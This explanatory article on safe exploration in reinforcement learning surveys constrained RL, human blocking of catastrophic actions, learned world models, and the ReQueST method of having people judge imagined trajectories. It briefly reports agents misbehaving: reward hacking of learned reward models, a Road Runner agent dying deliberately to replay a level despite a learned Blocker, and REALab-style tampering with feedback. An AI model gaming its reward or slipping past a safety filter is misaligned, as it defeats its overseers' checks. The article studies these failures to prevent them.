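# Safe exploration without a hand-built simulator: learning the environment from demonstrations

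## Why learning by trial and error is unsafe without a simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn this way without causing serious harm. Developers usually avoid the problem by training the agent in a simulator, a program written to mimic the real environment, where a crash does no harm, but for many tasks nobody has written one. A possible substitute is recordings of people, or other trusted controllers, behaving mostly or wholly safely. An agent can infer from these recordings how the environment works, or which parts of it to avoid.

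### An agent at a cliff edge

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a virtual arena with three apples and no walls, where an agent must eat the apples without falling off. The arena's *state* consists of the agent's position, the direction it faces and which apples remain. The agent receives only a small colour image of the state, called its *observation*, and responds with an *action*, here some amount of movement and turning. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule that chooses actions based on observations, and is in practice a neural network. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and gives a *reward*, here +1 for an apple and −1 for a fall. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of observations and actions, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. A *demonstration* is a trajectory produced by a person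 or another trusted controller, whether or not it completes the task.

At the start, the network's weights are random and the agent wanders. It can't tell the edge from the rest of the floor until it has fallen off and received a reward of −1. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to the fall only slightly less likely, and the next episode starts from a different spot, on a floor of a different colour. The standard agent that Rahtz and colleagues trained learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first.

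Dario Amodei and colleagues describe the general problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). To learn, an agent has to explore, which means taking actions that look worse than its current best guess because they may be informative. These are also the actions whose consequences it understands least. In an Atari game, the worst outcome is a low score, but a robot helicopter can crash. Common exploration rules ignore this difference. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks an action at random, and R-max treats whatever the agent has not yet tried as promising. More sophisticated exploration could even be more dangerous, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more harm than one that acts at random.

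Engineers can often hard-code a safeguard, such as a routine that makes a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works if the designers can list in advance everything that might go wrong, which Amodei and colleagues doubted anyone could do for an agent running a power grid. They also thought that a little prior knowledge should help a lot. For example, a person needs to know very little about tigers to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. The approaches they listed included learning from demonstrations and exploring in simulation, which can be combined by learning the simulator from demonstrations.

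### Rewards, costs and budgets

A bigger penalty for falling does not guarantee that an agent will avoid falls. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent facing a penalty of −100 for a collision may still collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere, or if its estimates extrapolate badly. A harsher penalty can also stop the agent from learning. When Rahtz and colleagues tried −5 and −10 for a fall, their standard agent no longer converged on a working policy. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) points out that a designer cannot work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training.

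OpenAI proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formulation of safe exploration when it released its benchmark *Safety Gym* (2019). The announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine at the outset. If trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after fines. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

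Formally, a second signal, the *cost* c(s, a) ≥ 0, marks unsafe states or actions and stays separate from the reward. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy over an episode and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where d is a budget that the designer chooses. Many algorithms solve a relaxed version,

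$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d),$$

in which λ plays the part of the adjustable fine, rising while the measured cost exceeds d.

The budget limits only the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still have episodes that far exceed it. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget. They tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and found that the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget on average. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average. The one that met it, with a mean of 19, had a worst-tenth average of 139 and barely performed the task. *From Cumulative Constraints to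 Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one response, which is to check every action against a threshold that depends on how much of the budget remains.

A more basic difficulty is that the formulation makes two assumptions. The first is that someone can write a correct cost function. A mistake there produces an unsafe agent, just as a mistake in the reward does. Ray and colleagues accept this objection but answer that developers can learn costs from human data too. They expect a learned cost to transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is assembling. The second assumption is that the agent has somewhere harmless to break the rules. The algorithm can adjust λ only after the agent has incurred some cost, so the constrained framework permits violations during training, as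 Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) note in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*.

The timing of a violation therefore matters. A state is unsafe if the people responsible want the agent never to enter it. A training-time violation is a real entry into an unsafe state before deployment, and a deployment-time violation is a real entry by the finished agent. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring both, because a policy that ends up safe may have done serious damage during training. The training-time count should include accidents that people have while collecting data. Rahtz and colleagues count this way, including every fall that happened when their contractors walked off the edge while recording trajectories.

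### What a hand-built simulator provides

In a simulator, the 900 falls happen only in software. The agent can try any action in any state, see what happens, and start again, usually much faster than real time. Developers can also test the finished agent there before anyone depends on it.

Building a simulator requires knowing the environment well enough to write it down. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to be missing or too crude for many problems, especially those involving people or very complex systems. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error* that it is hard to simulate how a person would change strategy in response to an AI system, and that tasks involving people are the ones where safety matters most. Amodei and colleagues thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly.

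### Copying, learning from records, and human blocking

Imitation learning avoids exploration altogether. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a network learns from demonstrations to predict the expert's action in each state, and the agent takes the predicted action. The agent's first mistake puts it in a state that no demonstration contains, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that an imitator that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. For an error rate of one in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, that is up to ten mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if errors never led to further errors.

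Their remedy, DAgger, lets the imitator act, asks the expert what the right action would have been in each state it reached, and retrains on the growing dataset. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover quickly from the imitator's errors. However, a half-trained imitator has to reach those states in the real environment.

Without such extra interaction, the worst case is even worse for robots and vehicles, whose actions vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. An imitator can avoid this by committing to several actions at a time or by drawing actions from a diffusion model (the kind of network behind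 many image generators). Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path can also prevent it. But the imitator still cannot discover anything better than what the demonstrators did.

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of trajectories with rewards attached to search for a policy with a higher return than those that produced the data. In the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions about actions that nobody took. The quality of these answers depends on coverage, meaning how much of the relevant range of states and actions the data contains. The network may overestimate the return of out-of-distribution actions, those unlike anything in the data, and a search for the highest estimate tends to select the overestimated actions. Most methods therefore treat unfamiliar actions pessimistically,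 which *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies as the field's dominant design principle.

To teach an agent safety, the data usually also have to contain accidents. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses datasets in which fewer than 3% of trajectories have zero safety cost, too few to train on alone. The experimenters instead kept the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. The resulting agent stayed within its cost limit, generally with lower returns, but even this selection included some violations. These datasets come from simulated tasks; in a real setting, collecting them would have required real accidents. Rahtz and colleagues also observe that with no simulator, there may be no way to estimate how safe an offline agent is without risking an accident.

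Saunders and colleagues tried a third approach, in which the agent explores under human supervision. The overseer watches every frame of a game and, whenever the agent proposes a catastrophic action, substitutes a safe one and penalizes the agent. The researchers use these decisions to train a second network, the Blocker, which later replaces the overseer. The Blocker is an early example of a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would lead to danger.

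Saunders and colleagues tested their blocking scheme on three Atari games with about four hours of human oversight. In Pong the catastrophe was moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. Both agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes. The researchers also trained agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes but were not blocked, and these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong this was due to catastrophic forgetting, as the network lost what it had learned about the danger while it kept training and had to learn it again.

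Oversight worked less well in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment lets the agent replay that level for more points, and after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait at the very top of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data contained too few similar cases, so it failed to stop this. Correcting labels for twenty minutes and then retraining reduced the death rate to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but did not achieve the goal of zero deaths.

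The labour is the larger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

the seconds a person needs per observation, times the number of observations for each catastrophic one, times the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The ratio ρ was low only because a fresh agent attempts catastrophes constantly. With an agent that already mostly avoided them, ρ would be about 100,000 and the same simple lesson would take 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with far more rooms to explore, they put the figure at a year or more. The scheme also needs an environment slow enough for a person to react, and dangers that a last-moment correction can avert.

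Robotics still uses human takeover. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most current systems leave the operator to decide when to step in and what to do. The paper's own method gives both decisions to a second learning agent and keeps the person as a backup.

### Planning inside a learned model

Saunders and colleagues suggest, as a possible improvement, that the agent learn a model of the world by exploring only its safe regions, then use the model to work out what would be catastrophic. They note that chemists know to avoid exposure to certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them.

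Here, a *world model* is a neural network, trained on trajectories, that predicts what follows from an action. Repeatedly feeding its prediction back in with a further action produces a sequence of predicted states, called an *imagined rollout*, without the agent taking any real action. The simplest way to act on such rollouts is *model predictive control* (MPC), in which the agent imagines many action sequences, carries out the start of the best one, and plans again.

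Suppose the agent stands near the cliff with an apple off to its left, and considers two sequences of three actions. The world model predicts the states, and a second network, a reward model trained on human judgements, scores them:

| Action sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward, forward, forward | +2 | +3 | −20 (over the edge) | −15 |
| turn left, forward, forward | 0 | +1 | +4 (at the apple) | +5 |

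MPC picks the second sequence. The agent turns left, observes where it ended up, and predicts the outcomes of a new set of sequences from there, so that small prediction errors don't accumulate. If it had looked only two steps ahead, the totals would have been 5 and 1, and it would have moved towards the edge. Real systems compare many more sequences. Rahtz and colleagues' agent predicts the outcomes of 128 random sequences of 100 steps, carries out the first 50 actions of the best one, and replans. Latyshev and colleagues again keep cost separate from reward, discarding sequences whose predicted cost is too high before comparing the rewards of the rest.

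The −20 in the table represents a fall that never happened. Whether the world model could predict that fall depends on its training data, and in many "safe" world-model methods those data come from the agent's own trial and error. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) used a world model that predicts cost as well as reward, and their finished agents incurred almost no cost on a set of simulated navigation tasks. On the camera-based tasks, one version earned about as much reward as earlier world-model methods at 94.3% less cost. But the model learned from the agent's own actions in the environment and their results, over two million training steps. Any collisions during those steps were safety violations, even though the finished agents incurred almost no cost. Huang and colleagues suggest pre-training the world model on existing data as future work.

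Latyshev and colleagues describe a conflict in which learning an accurate world model seems to require visiting unsafe states, but an agent can't avoid every unsafe state unless it already knows the hazards. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data rather than randomness in the environment, is greatest in the places a careful data collector avoids. Methods such as ReQueST can learn their world model from people exploring carefully, which prevents accidents by the agent during data collection, but the model must then predict accidents such as falls from recordings that contain almost none.

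## ReQueST: asking people to judge imagined behaviour

A world model predicts where an action will lead, but not whether anyone would object. In the cliff-edge example, the score of −20 came from a separate reward model, which people had to train to score falls as bad. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, point out that in earlier methods of learning from human feedback, people judged recordings of the agent's own behaviour. With these methods, people can label a fall as bad only after the agent has fallen. That is too late for mistakes such as driving a robot into a ditch or writing an embarrassing email to one's boss, which are Leike and Reddy's two examples.

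*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed asking people to judge behaviour that has never happened. Its method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation"), uses a world model to compose short imagined trajectories, shows them to a person, and trains the reward model on the person's judgements. In the version published in 2020, Reddy and colleagues describe these queries as "what if?" questions. The agent does not act in the real environment until the reward model is ready. The person knows the task and its dangers but has limited time, so the method has to choose its questions well.

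### From recordings to a planning agent

One of the test environments, for example, is Car Racing, a video game that shows a car from above on a winding track. The driver should cover as many new patches of road as possible while staying off the grass. The game stands in for the real world, so driving onto the grass counts as a real violation only when it happens in the game rather than in imagined behaviour.

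ReQueST begins by fitting a generative model of trajectories to recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. The recordings need no rewards and can come from random driving or safe demonstrations. The generative model consists of a model of the states in which episodes begin and a world model. The states in Car Racing are images, so one network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the next list from the current one and the action. A decoder turns the predicted lists back into images for people to view. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, compressing each 84 × 84 pixel image into 32 numbers.

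Together, the two parts measure how plausible a trajectory τ is. If τ passes through the states s₀, s₁, … under the actions a₀, a₁, …, then

$$\log p(\tau) = \log p(s_0) + \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

This number is high for a car that drives along the road and low for one that jumps to a distant field in a single step.

ReQueST then repeatedly synthesises a few imagined trajectories, and the person labels each transition in them as good, unsafe or neutral. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' version of Car Racing, "good" means reaching a new patch of road, "unsafe" means touching the grass or kerb, and "neutral" means staying on road the car has already covered.

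These labels train the reward model, which is an *ensemble*: several networks that learn the same job separately, so that they tend to agree where the labels settle the matter and differ where they don't. For each transition, network i outputs a probability $p_i(c \mid s, a, s')$ for every label c. Each label carries a fixed reward $r_c$, and the predicted reward is the average over the m networks:

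$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{c} r_c \, p_i(c \mid s,a,s').$$

Kazantzidis and colleagues set the rewards to 10 for good, −1 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, and used four networks. Suppose there were only two, and the transition to be judged showed a car at the edge of the road. One network gives probabilities of 80% good, 10% unsafe and 10% neutral, for a reward of 7.9. The other gives 10% good, 80% unsafe and 10% neutral, for a reward of 0.2. The predicted reward is the average, 4.05, and the transition is worth asking a person about because the two networks' predictions are so far apart.

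After each batch of labels, ReQueST retrains the ensemble and uses it to synthesise new queries for the person to label. The loop ends when the person is satisfied with the reward model's predictions. An agent acts in the real environment only after that, planning with MPC as in the cliff example.

In this scheme, the unsafe label lowers the reward but doesn't set a separate limit on unsafe behaviour. With the values above, one new patch of road makes up for ten steps on the grass, so an agent can gain reward by cutting a corner across the grass. The designer therefore still has to choose the right penalty, in the form of a reward value for "unsafe". Kazantzidis and colleagues likewise object that ReQueST learns safely but has no mechanism aimed at safety during deployment.

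### Choosing the questions

A thousand clips of a car in the middle of a straight road would teach the reward model nothing about grass. The ideal query is the one whose answer would most improve the finished agent, but finding it would mean working out how each possible answer would change the reward model, and how that would change the agent's behaviour. ReQueST uses cheaper substitutes. It searches for the trajectory that maximises

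$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where J(τ) estimates how informative the trajectory would be and λ ≥ 0 sets how much plausibility matters.

The search uses gradients, as neural network training does, but it adjusts the trajectory and keeps the weights fixed. The program repeatedly computes how a small change to each part of the trajectory would alter the objective, then shifts the trajectory in the direction that raises the objective. The search is slow, taking more than three minutes for each 50-step trajectory in Kazantzidis and colleagues' experiments.

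ReQueST uses four versions of J, each aimed at a different weakness in the reward model. The last column of the table describes Car Racing clips that Reddy and colleagues published, which ReQueST generated when tuned to produce realistic queries.

| J favours | Weakness it should expose | Resulting clip |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | Transitions that the labels so far leave undecided | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
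| High predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
| Low predicted reward | Too few examples of unsafe states | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | Kinds of state that nobody has yet labelled | The car stays still |

Disagreement is the most direct sign that a label would help, but it isn't enough, because networks trained on the same few labels can agree on a wrong prediction. Novelty queries help in that case because they select unfamiliar trajectories regardless of predicted reward. Low-reward queries add examples that a competent agent's own recordings would mostly lack, since an agent that seeks reward has no reason to drive onto the grass. They can also correct excessive caution if the person finds nothing wrong with a trajectory that has a very low predicted reward.

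### Finding reward hacks before deployment

The high-reward queries test for *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward rather than by doing the task. A learned reward model is especially vulnerable to this because a planner that searches for the highest score tends to pick states whose reward the model overestimates, as in offline reinforcement learning.

ReQueST carries out almost the same search ahead of time. It finds the trajectory that the current reward model scores highest and asks the person to label it. If the trajectory shows the task done well, the label confirms the score. If it shows a hack, the label lowers the score, and the next search has to find a different trajectory. Reddy and colleagues found that this process corrected reward hacking before they deployed the agent.

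Their navigation experiment shows this kind of error. The agent has to reach a goal region in a square while avoiding a trap. Some of the comparison methods learned where the goal was but had no labels from the far side of the square, and their reward models extended the goal's high reward into that area, including the trap. Nothing in such a model would steer a planner away from the trap. A query chosen for high predicted reward could land in the same area, and one label of "unsafe" or "neutral" there would start to correct the reward model.

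This protection is limited because the person judges the predicted pictures, not what would really happen. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that a car can take a hairpin bend at full speed. The person sees the car stay on the road and labels the clip "good", which is correct for what the clip shows, but the real car would skid onto the grass. More labels would not help, because the reward model is already right and the error is in the world model.

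### Realistic queries and informative ones

The weight λ controls how improbable a query can be under the world model. Suppose one candidate query shows the car appearing in the middle of a field, with J = 0.9 and log p = −20, and another shows it drifting off the road, with J = 0.5 and log p = −5. If λ = 0, ReQueST ignores plausibility and selects the field. If λ = 0.1, the totals J + λ log p are −1.1 for the field and 0 for the drift, so it selects the drift.

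At λ = 0, the world model does not affect the query, so the search can place the agent anywhere. As λ goes to infinity, the search can choose only the actions, and the world model determines every state that follows.

A realistic query stays near states that the recordings already contain, so it may miss a danger that lies elsewhere. An unrealistic query can reach that danger, but it may also waste the person's time on a situation that could never arise. When Reddy and colleagues tuned ReQueST to favour information over realism, three of the four kinds of clip kept their general character and became more extreme. The fourth, the novelty clip, changed completely, with the car heading for the white void beyond the edge of the map instead of staying still.

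### A trap behind the goal

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three domains. The simplest is MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Each action is a guess at the digit and has no further consequences, so the domain involves no planning and tests only how well the method chooses its questions.

In the navigation task, the state is a position in a square with corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The goal region is towards the lower left and the trap is towards the upper right. During training the agent starts at (0, 0), close to the goal. For the test, the experimenters moved the start to (1, 1), so the agent had to go around the trap.

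Methods that learn from an agent's real behaviour do badly here because the agent finds the goal almost at once and has no reason to explore further, so nobody ever labels the trap. The agent may well avoid accidents in training, but if it later starts beside the trap, it won't have learned to avoid it. ReQueST can instead synthesise positions in and around the trap and ask people to label them.

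The resulting reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and in the test the agent never entered the trap. Leike and Reddy's published curves show ReQueST's crash rate falling from about 90%, when the reward model had few labels, to near zero as the labels accumulated. Agents trained by the comparison methods kept crashing in roughly 70 to 90% of episodes, with a success rate of about zero. ReQueST's success rate settled at roughly 60 to 80%, so in a fair number of episodes the agent avoided the trap without reaching the goal.

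These are the strongest safety figures in the paper, but the set-up avoids the main difficulty, which is learning a world model. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rule for the agent's movement by hand, so the planner had a perfect simulator. Each query was a single step, and λ was 0, so a query could begin inside the trap without showing how the agent got there. They had also designed the task so that unrealistic queries would do best. A trajectory that starts at (0, 0) is unlikely to reach a trap on the far side of the goal, so a method restricted to probable trajectories will tend to miss it.

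The navigation result therefore supports the narrower claim that an agent can learn to avoid a danger it has never encountered if it can predict its own movements perfectly and someone can label any state on request.

### Driving from images

Car Racing is the harder test because ReQueST had to learn the world model from images. In Leike and Reddy's curves, the ReQueST agent's reward peaked at nearly 1,700, while agents trained by the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. The ReQueST agent also covered more new road and kept off the grass better.

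The best setting for λ in Car Racing was at the opposite extreme from the navigation task. It made queries fully realistic, so they began from real recorded states and followed the world model's predictions from there. The settings probably differ because the two tasks have different kinds of state. In the navigation task, any pair of coordinates in the square is a possible position, so an unconstrained search can't produce nonsense. A Car Racing state is a list of 32 numbers, and most such lists don't decode to a sensible picture of a car on a track, so a search that ignores plausibility can easily produce a meaningless one.

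No setting of λ was therefore best everywhere, and neither was any of the four query types. The researchers removed the query types one at a time and found that the usefulness of each depended on the domain and on how many labels they had already collected. Anyone who applies ReQueST to a new task has to find these settings again. In a game, that means running the finished agent under each setting and comparing results, but in a real environment some of those runs could end in accidents.

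When Reddy and colleagues started the agent from the same states in the test as in training, ReQueST's advantage disappeared. This fits the explanation for the navigation task, since an agent that always starts beside the goal doesn't need to learn about the trap. ReQueST helps at deployment because its reward model stays accurate when the agent reaches unusual states. It also makes training safer, even if the starting states don't change, because the person can label unsafe states without the agent entering them.

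### Replacing the simulated user

A program answered all the questions in these experiments in place of a person. In the documentation for their released *ReQueST* code, Reddy and colleagues state that all the labels came from "a synthetic oracle instead of a real human". This is a small simplification for the navigation task, since a program can check whether a point lies inside the trap as reliably as a person could.

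In Car Racing it is a larger one. The game's program can compute the reward for a real state of the game, but not for a picture generated by a neural network. According to Kazantzidis and colleagues, the simulated user was therefore itself a reward model, trained on a large number of expert and random demonstrations from the real environment. Unlike a person, this model is not affected by fatigue, and it gives an answer for every frame, however blurred. It had also learned what grass looks like from real recordings, so it supplied knowledge that is supposed to come from a person.

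Kazantzidis and colleagues repeated the Car Racing experiment with a real person, who had problems that a simulated user would never report. The patches of road were hard to see in the imagined frames, so the labeller had to infer from the accelerator and from an approaching bend whether the car had reached a new patch. Artefacts made some frames impossible to judge, and the interface included a button for skipping them.

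The best agent overall used 3,675 labels, 49 for each of 75 clips. At an average of 1.66 seconds per label, that is about 102 minutes of work, not counting the wait while the computer composed each clip. This is far less than the months of watching that Saunders and colleagues estimated a human overseer would need when accidents are rare.

Kazantzidis and colleagues compared ReQueST's queries with clips that a person had produced by driving inside the world model, and labelled both sets in the same way. ReQueST's queries scored 14.38 on a measure of how varied the states within a clip are, while the human-driven clips scored 25.64. The agent trained on ReQueST's queries also earned a lower return, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.06 over ten trials per method), and the two agents did not differ in how much they drove on the grass. An optimiser that searches for informative behaviour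 may find less of it than a person who knows the game, at least when the optimiser is restricted to realistic behaviour.

### Who pays for the exploration

ReQueST has to train a world model on recordings before it can generate imagined behaviour for people to judge. Rahtz and colleagues note that the original experiments collected these recordings through random exploration, which could itself be unsafe. In Car Racing, a car driven at random soon ends up on the grass. If violations during data collection count as training-time violations, then ReQueST had some in Car Racing, and the crash rates of the finished agents do not include them.

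Reddy and colleagues reply that the accidents that occur while collecting data for the world model can be spread over later tasks. The model describes how the environment behaves, not what anyone wants, so it can be reused with many reward models. If random driving puts a car on the grass 1,000 times and the resulting world model supports 20 tasks, that averages 50 accidents per task, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would cause new accidents for every task.

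This argument is good where accidents do little harm and there are many tasks. It is much weaker where a single accident is unacceptable, because spreading the accidents over more tasks lowers the number per task but not the total. It also assumes that the later tasks take place in the parts of the environment that the recordings cover. A world model fitted to slow driving in a car park is of little use for predicting what happens on a motorway, and extending it would require more exploration.

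Leike and Reddy mention safe expert demonstrations as an alternative source of data, which would avoid accidents during data collection. But safe data would make it harder for ReQueST to compose useful queries. The term log p(τ) favours trajectories that resemble the recordings. If every recorded driver stayed on the road, a trajectory that leaves the road is improbable, and a large λ steers the queries away from the grass, which is what the reward model most needs to learn about. Even if a query does leave the road, the world model has to generate images of the car on grass without having been trained on any. A small λ avoids the first problem, but realistic queries worked best in Car Racing, where the world model had learned from random driving.

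The original experiments could not show whether this problem makes the method unworkable, because none of them combined a learned world model with careful demonstrations. Leike and Reddy also acknowledged that world models are hard to obtain for visual environments with complex dynamics, and that they had tried only simulated environments with fairly simple dynamics. They proposed testing the method in three-dimensional environments next. Rahtz and colleagues did this in the apple arena, with people supplying both the recordings and the judgements.

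## An apple-collecting agent trained on human data

In a 2022 study, Rahtz and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, tested whether ReQueST was practical outside simple two-dimensional games. A world model trained on recordings of people would have to produce three-dimensional scenes clear enough for other people to judge, and the method could not require too much human work. Unlike in the original experiments, people supplied all the data, the agent saw the scene from a first-person view, and people judged each clip by drawing a curve instead of choosing among three labels.

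As in Car Racing, a program stood in for the real world, in this case an arena built with the Unity game engine.

### Two dangers, three arena sizes

Two of the three apples lie in the open. The third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode ends when the agent eats the third apple or after 900 steps (about 15 seconds). The agent's starting point, the positions of the open apples and the colours of the walls and floor change at random between episodes.

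In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no outer walls, and a fall ends the episode. In the dangerous-blocks version, the hazard is a pair of red blocks on the floor, and any contact with a block counts as a violation. The distance between the blocks encodes the reward for any agent that learns from the arena's own reward signal, so such an agent changes the reward it receives when it bumps into a block. This design comes from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a platform for studying *tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the feedback on its performance.

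Each version comes in three sizes. The apples are equally far from the agent's starting point in all three, but the smallest arena is the hardest because its edge or blocks are closer, leaving the agent less room for steering errors.

### Recording careful exploration

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours walking around the arena using keyboard controls. These 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 trajectories, or roughly 10 million frames. The contractors had instructions to take great care not to fall or touch a block, but otherwise to explore. They were to visit the gate, the middle and the edges, look at things from many angles, walk backwards, spend some recordings just turning around, and sometimes leave the apples alone.

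Recordings of people efficiently eating apples would have been a poor basis for a world model. If everyone who sees an apple walks towards it, a network can predict the next frame well without using the action. It would then show the apple getting closer even when the planner proposed turning away. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated world of four rooms. With little expert data, the world model predicted the expert's most likely move whatever action it received. With more expert data, it responded almost perfectly to actions, so exploration reduces the amount of data needed, at least in a world that small.

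The keyboard offered only a few fixed actions, but the agent would later be able to move and turn by any amount. The software therefore randomly varied the size of each movement. This gave the model examples of the whole range but made the controls jerky.

More recent evidence also favours human exploration. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) took a world model trained on 200 simulated tasks and gave it 50 new trajectories for each of ten unfamiliar tasks. The trajectories came from people playing, expert policies or random movement. The human data led to the most accurate video predictions, but half of the test recordings were also human play, which probably helped. An agent planning with the model scored 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1 after either human or expert data, and 0.228 after random data, which suggests that random movement leaves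 out much of what the model needs for planning.

A robot can also do the exploring. In *PlayWorld* (2026), a robot plays with objects under a trained policy chosen to make its behaviour diverse. This saves human labour, but any accidents during play happen in the real world.

Rahtz and colleagues had to check that their contractors had explored, because the task was dull and some people stood still or walked in a straight line for much of a recording. The researchers watched grids of videos at high speed. For each trajectory, they also counted how often the contractor did nothing, how often they changed action and how many different actions they used. To check coverage, they used the arena's true rewards to see whether enough recordings showed an apple being eaten. True rewards would not be available in a real environment, so they suggest training classifiers to recognise the important situations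 and counting how often each occurs.

### Predicting many steps ahead

The world model has the same three parts as the one for Car Racing, but its encoder compresses all the frames so far in an episode into one list of numbers. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so the encoder needs the earlier frames to include information about apples that are now behind the agent. Rahtz and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the six arenas, which took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

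Predicting the next frame is the simplest training objective, but it teaches a network too little, as Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) explain in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*. The next frame looks almost like the last one, so a network can predict it without remembering the layout of the surroundings. To predict a frame far in the future, it has to remember what is out of view. They found that training on more distant frames, up to a certain distance, made it easier to reconstruct a map of the surroundings from the network's memory.

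Rahtz and colleagues used the same idea. For each trajectory, the program picks six random starting steps $t_i$. From each one, the model predicts the next 150 steps, using the recorded actions but none of the later frames. The program then picks ten of those steps at random, the set $K_i$, and compares the predicted frames $\hat o$ with the recorded frames $o$:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \sum_{k \in K_i} \left\| \hat o_{t_i+k} - o_{t_i+k} \right\|^2 .$$

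Comparing ten frames instead of all 150 saves memory. The planner later looks only 100 steps ahead, which is within the range the model was trained to predict.

### Sketching a reward

*Reward sketching*, in which people judge behaviour by drawing a curve, comes from robotics. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019), people moved through a video of a robot arm while drawing its progress towards a goal. One person could annotate hundreds of frames a minute. The technique works when people can tell which of two moments is closer to success. It works poorly for walking, which repeats the same cycle, and for tasks where speed matters.

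The contractors in the apple study sketched 50-step clips generated by the world model. Their instructions gave these heights, which the researchers rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| What the clip shows | Height of the curve |
|---|---|
| No apple in view, or too blurred to tell | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
| An apple close by | 5 |
| The agent moving closer to it | 7.5 |
| An apple very close | 10 |
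| The agent too close to the edge or a block, or falling | −10 |

The instructions ruled out heights between −10 and 0, so contractors could not mark a situation as partly dangerous. If the agent was near both an apple and the edge, the contractor was to draw −10, so the penalty began before any accident.

In the first round, one contractor spent eight hours sketching 500 clips of random movement. The second round took two hours and covered 200 clips. Half were optimised for high predicted reward and half for low, which are two of ReQueST's query types. In total, people spent 16 times as long recording how the arena works as judging behaviour in it.

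Cabi and colleagues found that people agreed on which moments in a video were better than others but often used different overall scales, so they trained their reward model to rank frames within a video and to recognise success. Rahtz and colleagues instead trained their network to reproduce the heights people drew, so inconsistent drawing led directly to errors in the reward.

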